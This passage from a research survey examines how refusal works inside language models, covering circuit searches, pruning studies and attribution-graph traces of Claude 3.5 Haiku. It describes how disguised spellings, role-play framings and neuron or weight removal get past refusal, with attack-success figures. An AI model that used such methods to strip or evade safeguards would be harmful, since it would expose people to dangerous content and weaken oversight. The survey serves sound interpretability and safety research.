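| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refusals | 35.9 | 0.6 | 42.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Attack success | 42.1 | 88.1 | 35.2 |

Removing the circuits ended nearly all refusals. The judge found harmful content in about nine out of ten replies, so the edited models could still write coherent text. The random control supports the claim that these particular neurons matter in Llama and Mistral. The support is weaker for Qwen, where removing random neurons nearly doubled the attack success rate, an increase more than half as large as the one from removing the circuit. Refusal in Qwen may be easy to damage in many ways. The researchers also drew only one random set for each model, so another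 draw could have given different results.

### Several circuits in one model

Yu, Huang and colleagues also repeated the search several times on a single saved state, or checkpoint, of Llama-3-8B. Each search found a circuit that could refuse on its own, but the circuits overlapped by only 26 per cent on average. The measure is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

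J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

This measure makes the overlap look smaller than it is, because it divides the shared neurons by all the different neurons in the two circuits. Two circuits of 10,000 neurons that share 4,130 contain 15,870 different neurons, so the measure gives 26 per cent, although each circuit shares about 41 per cent of its neurons with the other. Two random sets of this size, drawn from a million neurons, would share only about 100. The circuits have a substantial common core, but more than half of each varies from one search to the next. Yu, Huang and colleagues suggest that the core may serve basic language ability, but they did not test this.

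Other studies find that circuits are often not unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks so small that every candidate circuit could be listed, and found several that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found alternative sets of neurons in pretrained language models, more often when the model had low confidence in its answer. Base models usually have low confidence about whether to refuse, so their refusal circuits may be unusually variable. If so, independent searches should find more similar circuits as safety training makes refusal more certain.

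Yu, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse and searched for its refusal circuit at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous circuit. The overlap between circuits at consecutive checkpoints fell from 98 per cent at the beginning to 78 per cent after 20 checkpoints. Later circuits overlapped with the original by about 60 per cent. The researchers concluded that the circuit gradually gains and loses neurons during safety training. They suggest that these changes can also affect neurons the model needs for other tasks, which would help explain why safety training sometimes lowers general ability.

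The drift is hard to interpret because a search can also move between equally good circuits in a model that has not changed. The independent searches found circuits in one checkpoint that differed more than those the linked searches found before and after training, so a single model can contain circuits that differ by more than the drift. A better control would repeat the linked search on an unchanged checkpoint. If the overlap fell just as far, the drift would come from the search.

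### Discovery or construction

The mask may have created part of the circuit that the researchers report finding. Mistral refused 16 per cent of the BeaverTails requests, but the circuit of selected neurons refused all of them. A circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour would refuse roughly the same requests as the full model.

Choosing neurons is also a powerful way to program a network. A choice of 10,376 neurons, the size of the Llama circuit, from about a million can encode roughly 84,000 bits of information, as much as several pages of text. The search was short and may have used little of this capacity, but a stock refusal is only a few words long, so it may not have needed much.

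The search used only harmful requests, so its objective did not penalise selecting neurons that produce a refusal to every request. Yu, Huang and colleagues do not report how the isolated circuit handles harmless requests, which would largely settle whether it responds to harm. According to *Base LLMs refuse too*, intact base models refuse only about 3 per cent of harmless requests. If the isolated circuit also refused few of them, it would have to respond to harm in some way. If it refused harmless requests as well, such as how to bake bread, its perfect score on harmful requests would show only that a few neurons can produce a refusal.

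The researchers would have to count nonsense replies separately, since a model without 99 per cent of its MLP neurons may be unable to answer anything properly. As a useful second control, they could search for a circuit that always gives an unrelated stock reply, such as a remark about the weather. If that circuit were just as small, they could infer little about refusal from the small size of the refusal circuit.

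Even a good result on harmless requests would not show that the selected neurons recognise harm. The attention heads stay in place, and Weng, He and colleagues found that early attention layers contribute most to separating harmful from harmless requests, so the selected neurons might only turn the signal from those layers into words.

The removal experiment is better evidence of discovery because it starts from refusals that the intact model makes and shows that they depend on the removed neurons. It still has the same problem, though, because the search also chose the remaining network for its ability to give harmful answers.

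*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used a similar mask on safety-trained models. Removing 3.03 per cent of the attention heads and 0.79 per cent of the MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the attack success rate from 0.8 to 96.9 per cent. On AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful tasks, the rate rose from 7.9 to 81.5 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.7 to 64.2 per cent, so the model kept most of its general knowledge.

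Yu, Fu and colleagues also ran a circuit by itself, with only 0.32 per cent of the heads and 1.38 per cent of the neurons, and measured an attack success rate of zero. *SafeSeek* treats this as the same circuit as the one they removed, although the sizes differ. It also takes the zero as proof that the circuit refuses, but a network that writes only nonsense would score zero too. They recognise this problem in another experiment, where a low attack success rate came with a collapse in general ability. *SafeEvo* improves on this by counting explicit refusals.

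### How widely refusal is spread

Earlier work looked for individual weights instead of neurons. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight w in Llama-2-chat by

|w × ∂L/∂w|,

where L measures how improbable the model finds a given reply. The score estimates how much L would change if the weight were zero. They computed it for refusals and for ordinary tasks, then selected weights that scored highly for refusals only. Removing less than 3 per cent of the weights raised attack success from zero to over 90 per cent, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50 per cent (it was 58 per cent in the intact 7B model).

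Removing the weights with the highest refusal scores, including those that mattered for ordinary tasks, reduced accuracy to about 35 per cent. Many weights important for refusal are evidently also used for other tasks.

Wei, Huang and colleagues also tried to protect refusal by freezing the most important safety weights during further training. Training on 100 harmless examples raised attack success to 94 per cent with no weights frozen and to 89 per cent with two-thirds of the weights frozen. They suggest that the training created new routes around the frozen weights, which would let someone who retrains a model get past refusal without changing the weights that originally supported it.

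The weights selected also depend on the requests that researchers use to find them. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods on ten sets of harmful requests. They could not reproduce the results of one method. With the scoring rule above, 28 to 46 per cent of the weights that appeared in at least one selection appeared in all ten. When they excluded weights that also mattered for harmless requests, this overlap fell to between 15 and 26 per cent.

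Under this strict measure, a weight drops out of the common set if a single selection misses it, so the figures are not comparable with *SafeEvo*'s 26 per cent for pairs of circuits. Li and colleagues conclude that a stable safety region may not exist, or that current methods cannot find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found signs that a model can handle examples of the same task by different mechanisms. This could also explain the disagreement, because different sets of harmful requests could lead to different but equally real circuits.

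Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, worked with much larger units, each the whole attention part or whole MLP of a layer. They removed only the refusal direction from the outputs of selected units. In four models, they needed to do this to 28 to 48 per cent of the units before a chosen layer to get 88 to 101 per cent of the effect of removing the direction from the residual stream at that layer.

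They then edited only the units they had left out. Attack success was 1.6 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3 per cent in Phi-4 Mini, but 17.8 per cent in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Signals that support refusal are therefore more widely spread in the last two models.

Much of the gap between their result and a circuit of under 1 per cent comes from the size of the units. An MLP counts as involved even if only a few of its thousands of neurons matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, across several tasks, circuits made of whole components stayed similar from one example to the next but were also similar for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. A single percentage therefore can't measure how concentrated refusal is.

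### Features that wake up when others are removed

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of backups in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They used sparse autoencoders to find sets of features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B whose removal made the model answer a harmful request. This worked on about a third of 861 requests in Gemma and 70 per cent in Llama. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features worked on five requests in Gemma and none in Llama.

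Many features in these sets were inactive on these requests, 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama. When the researchers removed only the active features instead of the whole set, the number of requests that the models answered fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Since removing a feature that stays inactive should change nothing, the inactive features must have switched on once the others were gone, much as GPT-2's backup heads take over copying a name.

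It is less clear that the dormant features are backups for recognising harm. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active on tokens supplied by the chat template, nearly always on the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, and attention heads copy only from earlier tokens, so no information about the request can reach it. Features that become active there may support refusal in general, or may be a side effect of the edit, but they cannot detect what the user asked for. In Gemma, at least some of the dormant features do promote refusal. When the researchers forced them to be strongly active, the model declined to discuss the benefits of meditation.

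### Why overlapping pathways can fail together

The evidence favours many overlapping pathways over one narrow one, but they are not independent. Removing one of the circuits reported in *SafeEvo* stopped Llama-3-8B from refusing altogether, whereas if the circuits were separate, the others would still have produced refusals. The other circuits may rely on neurons they share with the removed one. They may also produce refusals only in isolation, when the neurons that favour answering are switched off, and be outweighed by those neurons in the full model. Researchers could test these explanations by removing one circuit and searching for another in what remains.

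Overlap of this kind gives little protection against prompts. An edit damages one part of the model and leaves the others to process the request as before, whereas a prompt changes the input to all of them. Suppose a model has five refusal circuits, and each misses one disguised request in ten. If their errors were independent, all five would miss one request in 100,000. If they all relied on the same signal of harm, they would fail together on one request in ten, as often as a single circuit.

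The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied drew attention heads away from the harmful request, which could make several refusal circuits fail together. Any later neurons that relied on those heads would have received a weaker signal, however many circuits they formed. Dormant features might compensate, but Prakash and colleagues activated them by deleting other features and left the effect of bypass prompts to future work.

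Redundancy would help more if the pathways relied on different evidence of harm. For example, one could respond to the user's request and another to the answer as the model writes it, so an attacker would have to hide the harm in both.

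## Disguised requests traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can miss the harm in a request and then detect it in its own answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked it for bomb-making instructions with the key word disguised. Haiku wrote out the hidden word, gave some information and refused after one sentence.

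Circuit searches such as *SafeEvo* look for components that matter across many requests. Lindsey and colleagues instead followed the computation on single prompts, one word of the answer at a time. This method can show when each step towards refusal happens.

### How an attribution graph works

The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs with features that are easier to interpret. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which only around a hundred are active at any token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

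An *attribution graph* maps how the active features contributed to one particular word of the answer. Its nodes include the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the candidates for the next token. The link from one feature to another has the strength

A = a × w,

where a is the first feature's activity and w is the weight that connects it to the second. The links into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this total passes a threshold.

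Suppose a feature for "making a bomb" has a threshold of 2.5. A "bomb" feature with activity 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, and a "make" feature with activity 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5. The total is 3.5, so the feature becomes active, but neither word would be enough alone. (The numbers are invented.)

The transcoder does not reproduce the model perfectly, so the graph also has *error nodes*, which make up the difference. They have outgoing links to features but no incoming links, and nobody can interpret them, so an explanation that leads back to an error node stops there.

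The method also copies the attention patterns from the model's ordinary run and holds them fixed, so the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to a particular token.

A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, it provides only hypotheses about Haiku. The researchers test these by suppressing or boosting groups of features in Haiku itself and seeing how its answer changes.

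### A plain request

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku directly how to make a bomb, it refused. They traced how the model produced the first word of its reply, "I", which opens most of its refusals. Before Haiku wrote anything, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons, which combined with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activated features for dangerous weapon requests, which joined with features that respond to conversations between a user and an assistant to activate general features for harmful requests and refusal. Those general features made "I" likely.

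The researchers tested a similar chain with a less obviously dangerous request, an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refused. When the researchers suppressed the features for that danger, it wrote the advertisement. When they suppressed the general features for harmful requests, it wrote a public warning against mixing the two. In the second case, Haiku evidently still represented the danger but no longer gave its usual refusal, which fits Zhao, Huang and colleagues' finding that recognising harm and refusing are separate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the refusal directions in earlier studies may represent harm in general, but add that Haiku's safety training may be stronger than that of the models in those studies.

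The researchers also found that, across prompts, features for specific harms, such as blackmail, feed into the general harmful-request features. The specific features respond mostly to the kind of text used in pretraining, while the general ones respond mostly to conversations with an assistant. Like Zhou and colleagues, the researchers infer that later training connects what a model learned about harm in pretraining to refusal. They also point out that transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features, but this is weak support because a transcoder that never saw conversations with an assistant would probably lack such features even if the model had them.

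### A request the model understands too late

The second prompt hid the word "bomb" in a small puzzle, and Haiku's first word was the solution. The graph shows no sign that Haiku had identified the subject before writing it. Separate features each promoted a part of the word, and their effects combined only in the scores for the next token. Haiku got the end of the word wrong about one time in ten, as one would expect if nothing inside it represented the whole word. The harmful-request features therefore had little input to activate them. This is a case of mismatched generalisation, since Haiku could solve the puzzle but its refusal training did not carry over to the disguised request.

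Once the word was in the answer, features for bombs became active, but Haiku still did not refuse. Two features that might have led to a refusal reached only about 30 and 10 per cent of the highest levels they reached under the plain question. Lindsey and colleagues think the model had not yet connected bombs with the request for instructions. The user's message asked how to make something and the model's answer named it, but the features for making a bomb stayed inactive.

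*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a test of this, which intervened at the word "bomb" in the answer. Boosting a "make a bomb" feature to ten times the activity it reached later in the answer brought the harmful-request features to 70 per cent of the level they reach when the question is asked plainly. The model then began its next sentence with "I" 85 per cent of the time and refused. Boosting a general "bomb" feature by a factor of 50 brought the harmful-request features to only 22 per cent, and the model began its next sentence with "I" 6 per cent of the time.

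The contrast is good evidence that immediate refusal depended on connecting the subject with the task. It also suggests that Haiku does more than add the two signals. In the invented example, a strong enough "bomb" signal could make up for a missing "make", but in Haiku it did not. The researchers suspect that attention heads failed to combine the two pieces of information.

Haiku then restated the task in its own words, mostly through features for copying and grammar. This put "make" and "bomb" side by side in the answer, a pairing the disguise had removed from the prompt. The features for making a bomb then rose to about 80 per cent of the level they reach when the question is asked plainly.

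### The pull of an unfinished sentence

Even then, Haiku usually continued. Right after it restated the task, it had about a 5 per cent chance of starting a refusal. One word later, it backed out in roughly 30 per cent of completions, for example by referring vaguely to materials it would not describe. Once it had named the first ingredient, the probability that it would continue the list was usually above 99 per cent at each step until the clause or sentence ended, based on the plausible alternatives the researchers examined.

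Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes the difficulty of refusing mid-sentence partly to a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. Pretraining teaches a model to finish sentences in ways that make sense, and another item makes much more sense in a half-finished list than an apology does. Safety training also acts mainly on the first words of an answer, which may make refusing mid-sentence even harder.

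Grammar explains the end of that sentence better than its beginning. After restating the task, Haiku could have declined grammatically, and it did so when the "bomb" feature was boosted. Changing one word of the puzzle also made it very likely to refuse at this point, although the sentence had begun the same way. Something other than grammar must therefore have favoured compliance there. The graph shows that the wording of the user's request activated features for giving instructions, which are a plausible cause.

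Haiku refused after the sentence ended, when features that mark the start of a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to promote the word "However". The researchers switched off the new-sentence features once with the attention patterns held fixed and once with them free to change.

| New-sentence features | Attention patterns | Most likely next word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Unchanged | "However" (59%) | Refusal |
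| Off | Held fixed | "I" (81%) | Refusal |
| Off | Free to change | A word continuing the instructions (98%) | Further compliance |

With attention fixed, the features affected only how the refusal began, but when attention could change, switching them off prevented the refusal altogether. Their influence on whether the model refuses therefore passes through attention, which the graph does not explain. As a further check, the researchers changed the prompt to delay the first sentence break, and the model complied somewhat more.

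### A weaker disguise that the model refused

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a third prompt, with a disguise that a reader would see through at once. They expected the result to fall between those of the other two prompts, with Haiku closer to complying than it was with the plain question. But Haiku refused immediately, and the graph suggested a different cause.

This time, the model assembled the word before it began to answer. Features for bombs became active and contributed directly to the harmful-request features. The researchers found no active features specifically for making a bomb, and the word "make" contributed only weakly to one early harmful-request feature.

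This was puzzling, because under the stronger disguise Haiku had represented the subject but not the task, and had complied. The "bomb" feature alone could not explain the refusal either, because it was more active on a plain question about how to detect a bomb, which Haiku answered. When Chen and Lindsey traced the early harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes.

The graph suggested that "make" hardly mattered to the refusal, so Haiku should still refuse if "make" were replaced with "detect". When the researchers tested this, Haiku refused the harmless question, wrongly implying that the user wanted to create a bomb. Under the stronger disguise, Haiku gave the same question a full and harmless answer.

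| How the prompt presents the word | Asked how to make a bomb | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | Refuses | Answers |
| Under the weaker disguise | Refuses | Refuses |
| Under the stronger disguise | Partly answers, then refuses | Answers |

The weaker disguise had the same effect when the researchers put it into the ordinary question about detection without the rest of the prompt. Further tests using only prompts and answers confirmed that this disguise made refusal more likely than ordinary spelling did.

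Chen and Lindsey speculate that Haiku had seen similar spellings in bypass prompts during training and had learned to refuse them. They found no direct evidence of this, such as a feature for obscured text that feeds the harmful-request features. The trace revealed an unexpected effect but could not explain why it occurs. Evidently, a disguise can add a reason to refuse as well as weaken the signal for harm, so hiding more of a request does not always bring a prompt closer to a successful bypass.

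The refusal mentioned creating a bomb, although the user had asked about detecting one. The graph for the word "creating" suggests that the opening words of the reply had committed Haiku to declining something. Features for bombs combined with features for naming a topic it would refuse, and creating bombs matched both.

Chen and Lindsey tested this by setting groups of features to minus ten times their normal activity. When they suppressed the features that promote the word "bomb", the features that promote "making" fell to 1 per cent of their original activity. Haiku finished the sentence by declining to identify or detect specific people or groups, which it normally refuses to do. When they instead suppressed the features for an assistant refusing, the "making" features became inactive and Haiku declined to advise on bomb detection, which described the question correctly but is not a topic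 it usually refuses.

In the second test, the sentence remained a refusal even though the researchers had suppressed the refusal features. The words already written were enough to sustain the refusal. This is more direct evidence than the compliance case that coherence with earlier text influences what the model writes next, because in the compliance case the researchers mainly observed probabilities. However, such strong suppression pushes the features far outside their normal range, so the test does not show how much they contribute to an ordinary reply.

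### How much the traces establish

Each trace explains one answer to one prompt, and changing a single word in the puzzle could change that answer. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists in some contexts. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes.

That selection matters especially for disguised requests. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, which Haiku refused. The researchers could not trace the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. They think the transcoder performs badly on such text because the text differs so much from typical prompts. The stronger bomb disguise used ordinary words, which may be why it was easier to trace. If so, the method is least useful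 for explaining the strangest bypass prompts, including meaningless suffixes like the one Arditi and colleagues studied.

The graphs are also poor at explaining why a refusal did not happen, because they show only active features. In another case study, features for familiar names suppressed a set of "can't answer" features that were otherwise active by default. A graph would omit those suppressed features, even though the model can answer because they are inactive. When Lindsey and colleagues studied the disguised request, they had to search for inactive refusal features separately.

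Feature labels can also be wrong. Examples from an open dataset made one feature look specific to making bombs, but Chen and Lindsey found that it was more active on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" (113.5 per cent of its highest value in those examples) than on "How to make a bomb" (89.3 per cent). They had avoided this mistake in their own analysis by using a different, internal dataset to label features. The explanation of the disguised request depends on telling "bomb" apart from "making a bomb", so a wrong label could undermine it. The boosting experiments support the distinction, because the two features had very different effects on Haiku whatever their labels.

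A more basic objection is that the transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs without reproducing its steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a tiny network whose workings the researchers had designed. The network's first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer computes whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced every output correctly but replaced the two steps with one, without using any features in the second layer.

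The researchers attribute this to the training objective, which penalises active features but adds little penalty when a feature that is already active also writes to later layers. They found indirect signs of the same problem in real models. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer transcoder's graphs came from the first two layers, whereas contributions were spread evenly across layers when a separate transcoder was trained for each layer.

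This weakens Lindsey and colleagues' claim that Haiku did not represent the hidden word as a whole before writing it, because a transcoder that skips intermediate steps could make such a representation seem absent when it was there. The misspellings support their account, but a probe trained to detect the subject from the vectors just before the first word would be a better test. The claim that Haiku had not connected the subject with the task is more secure, because it rests on interventions in the model itself.

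### Traces since Haiku

Researchers have since filled some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. These explanations were missing from the account of Haiku's late refusal. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, several groups have rebuilt the method for small open models and reproduced many of the original findings. Google DeepMind (2025) released transcoders for its Gemma 3 models in December, including tools for studying refusal and bypass prompts in the chat versions.

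Later traces of harmful answers have used smaller and often older models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares failed and successful bypass prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat, which is older than Haiku. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a prompt from a hurried user who is unsure about some pills, which the model sometimes answered with dangerous medical advice.

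Their method improves on the Haiku traces by covering more than 150 variants of the prompt, whose attack success rates ranged from zero to 88.5 per cent. It automatically sorts neurons into 20 clusters by which prompt words activate them and which answer words they promote. A language model then labels the clusters.

Llama gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of 50 replies to the original prompt. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88 per cent, although about a fifth of the replies were incoherent. Doubling the activity of another cluster, which responds to a word of complaint in the prompt, raised it to 90 per cent. Across the variants, harmful advice was less common when the first cluster contributed more (correlation −0.70) and more common when the second did (+0.71). A word that has nothing to do with medicine can therefore affect whether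 the model answers safely.

Another of their results shows that labels and correlations can mislead. The method named one cluster "medication safety deflection", and the cluster's contribution correlated negatively with harmful advice across variants (−0.57). Switching it off cut harmful advice from 28 per cent to zero, although both the label and the correlation suggested that this would make the model less safe.

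## Role-play prompts: harm is recognised but refusal weakens

The disguise that got past Claude 3.5 Haiku worked because the model did not identify the subject of the request until it had written the word for it. Role-play prompts state the harmful request plainly but surround it with a character for the model to play, an imagined situation and instructions for the answer. If a model recognises the harm in such a request and still complies, a later step in the safety pathway must have failed.

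Some studies have found that role-play prompts weaken refusal even though the model still recognises the request as harmful. Others have found that bypass prompts make the model represent harmful requests as harmless, which would mean the failure is in recognising harm. The two groups measured harm in different ways, and their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

### Two signals in two places

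Most of the evidence that harm and refusal are separate signals comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last assistant-start token. In Llama 2 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering cannot be used to tell the two directions apart. Asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm also did not fully separate them, because a vector that promotes refusal words would make the answer "No" more likely anyway.

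The conference slides of Zhao, Huang and colleagues describe a more informative version of the same test, which uses harmful requests. When asked about a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", which meant that making a bomb was harmless. Adding the refusal direction also changed the answer to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

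The researchers then took bypass prompts that used meaningless suffixes, persuasion or fixed templates, and scored each by which group of vectors it lay closer to. Refusal scores were low overall, but some kinds of prompt kept a high harmfulness score. A classifier built on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 recognised 75 per cent of the persuasion prompts that the model had failed to refuse. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful text, recognised 17.8 per cent. The harmfulness signal evidently remained for most of these persuasion prompts, although *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* makes the claim only for "certain jailbreak methods".

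The separation also appears in GPT-OSS, a newer open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, for which *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two signals. Refusals appeared to depend on harm in two of the four models compared and on moral content more broadly in a third, while the results for the fourth were unclear.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives a reason not to overinterpret the separation between the harm and refusal directions. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on four groups of 120 requests, harmful or harmless, with or without alarming words. The model refused every harmful request. It also refused 59 per cent of the harmless requests with alarming words, although a probe for harm gave them an average score of only 0.23. In this small model, refusal followed harm closely on plain harmful requests and diverged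 from it mostly through over-refusal. Researchers can therefore infer little about bypass prompts from a low cosine between the directions, and have to measure those prompts directly.

### Matched requests under role-play

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) made such measurements in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two standard collections. For each request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and requested type of answer. They placed both versions in the same four role-play framings.

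Role-play nearly eliminated refusal. The models refused between 41.0 and 99.4 per cent of the harmful requests when asked plainly, depending on the model and the collection. With role-play, the refusal rate averaged over the four framings fell to between 0 and 10.4 per cent.

To find where the safety pathway weakened, the researchers compared harmful and harmless requests inside the model. Let r be the average vector for harmful requests minus the average for their harmless counterparts, without role-play, and let d be the same difference with role-play. Their score is

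ρ = (d · r) / ‖r‖².

The score measures how much of the original difference remains along its original direction. A score of 1 means that role-play left that part of the difference unchanged, and 0 means that none of it remains. For example, if r is (4, 2), ‖r‖² is 20. A d of (3, 2) then gives a score of (12 + 4) / 20 = 0.8, and a d of (1, −1) gives (4 − 2) / 20 = 0.1.

Chowdhury and colleagues call the score *harmfulness retention* when they compute it at the tokens of the request and *refusal transfer* when they compute it at the assistant-start tokens. They considered only requests that the model refused when asked plainly, and separated those it still refused under role-play from those it no longer refused. The table gives the AdvBench results for the last quarter of each model's layers. Qwen3 has no results for surviving refusals because it refused nothing under role-play.

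| Model | Retention, refusal lost | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Retention was about the same whether or not the model still refused. Transfer was low in both cases, but two to three times as high when the model still refused. Results on HarmBench showed the same pattern, with somewhat higher scores. The researchers call this *safety-relay attenuation*, meaning that the difference between harmful and harmless requests stays strong at the request but weakens where the answer begins.

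The weakening came mostly from the difference shrinking and partly from its direction changing. In Llama, the difference at the assistant-start tokens shrank to 29 per cent of its original length, and its cosine with the original direction was 0.47. At the request, it kept 99 per cent of its length, and the cosine was 0.81.

The models refused few prompts under some framings (only two in one of the Qwen2.5 comparisons), so the averages for refusals could be unreliable. The researchers repeated the analysis without the smallest groups and with one shared reference direction for both outcomes. The gap in transfer remained in all three models on both collections.

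### What the two scores can establish

The retention score is weaker evidence that the model recognises harm than its name suggests. Role-play text that follows the request cannot change the vectors at the request, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this design partly guarantees high retention. Text before the request could have changed those vectors but mostly did not, which is a real finding. But harmful and harmless requests also use different words, so some of the retained difference may reflect vocabulary rather than a judgement about harm.

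A low transfer score describes the failure well but has a different problem, which is that it may be a result of the model's decision to answer rather than its cause. At the assistant-start tokens, a model's vectors largely reflect what it is about to do. Without role-play, the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one, but with role-play it answers both. The difference between the vectors for the two requests should therefore shrink at these tokens, whatever made the model stop refusing.

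The plain prompts for Llama and the Qwen models included a short standard system message, which the role-play prompts left out. Its absence could explain some of the change in these models. Gemma showed the same pattern, though its prompts differed only in the role-play because its format does not allow a system message. Role-play also greatly increased harmful answers in a separate experiment on the parts of the framings, which kept the system message the same throughout.

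That experiment divided each framing into the character, the situation and the final instructions, and tested every combination. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the average share of harmful answers was 13.9 per cent for plain requests. Each part alone raised it by 4 to 13 percentage points. Adding these effects gives about 22 points, but all three parts together raised the share by 66 points, to 80.2 per cent. A refusal threshold could produce this pattern if each part slightly lowered the total support for refusal.

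Letting Qwen3 reason before it answered did not restore refusal. Under role-play, it gave harmful answers to 91.6 per cent of the AdvBench requests with its reasoning mode on and 97.4 per cent with it off.

### Restoring refusal from inside the model

The scores are only correlations, so Chowdhury and colleagues also changed the vectors at the assistant-start tokens. In the *repair* test, they took role-play prompts that the model answered and added back the missing difference in one layer:

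h′ = h + α(r − d),

where α sets the strength. At the best settings, the model refused every request. In Llama this worked under all four framings.

The *ablation* test used plain harmful requests and removed the part of each vector that lay along r. At the best settings, up to 96.8 per cent of requests no longer led to a refusal. A strength of 1 removes this part exactly, and a higher strength reverses it. The strongest results in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 all used a strength of 2 or more, so they show the effect of reversing this part, which is a more drastic edit than removing it.

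These tests confirm that the vectors at the assistant-start tokens affect refusal, but they are weaker evidence about how role-play works. When transfer is low, d is small and the repair vector is mostly r, which is nearly the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues computed. Adding that direction makes models refuse almost anything. The researchers also chose the best settings on the same requests they used to compute the vectors, and they describe these tests as exploratory. Results were less consistent for Qwen3 than for the other models. Repair raised its refusal rate on AdvBench by about 100 percentage points under two framings and by 0.2 under another.

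In a more specific experiment, the researchers looked for the components responsible for the effect in Llama. They ran the same request with and without the part of the framing that describes the situation. In the run with the description, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer at the assistant-start tokens with the outputs from the run without it. The prompt was unchanged, but the share of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval 49.6 to 62.6) on 258 requests. Replacing the outputs of random groups of three heads had no comparable effect.

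This is the strongest causal result in the study because the experiment copied values that the model itself produced for the same request. The opposite replacement, putting the heads' role-play outputs into the run without the situation, raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. So the bypass depends heavily on these heads, but they can't produce most of it on their own. The experiment used one framing and one model. Of the 258 requests, 230 had also appeared in earlier stages of the analysis and could have influenced the choice of components.

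To find out what the heads respond to, the researchers tested one hypothesis, that the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Copying the heads' outputs between prompts with these two instructions changed the answers, but so did copying them between two wordings of the same instruction. For the final instructions of the framing, they found an MLP and a group of heads that had a larger effect together than either had alone. But the MLP's effect did not shrink when they held the heads at their original values, so the MLP does not seem to act through those heads. They conclude that they have shown "combined influence, not a pathway".

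Some of the edits also made models refuse harmless requests. Steering the models away from the average effect of the described situation raised refusal of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. A direction that restores only the model's response to harm should not raise refusal of these requests, so in Gemma, at least, the edit mostly produced general refusal.

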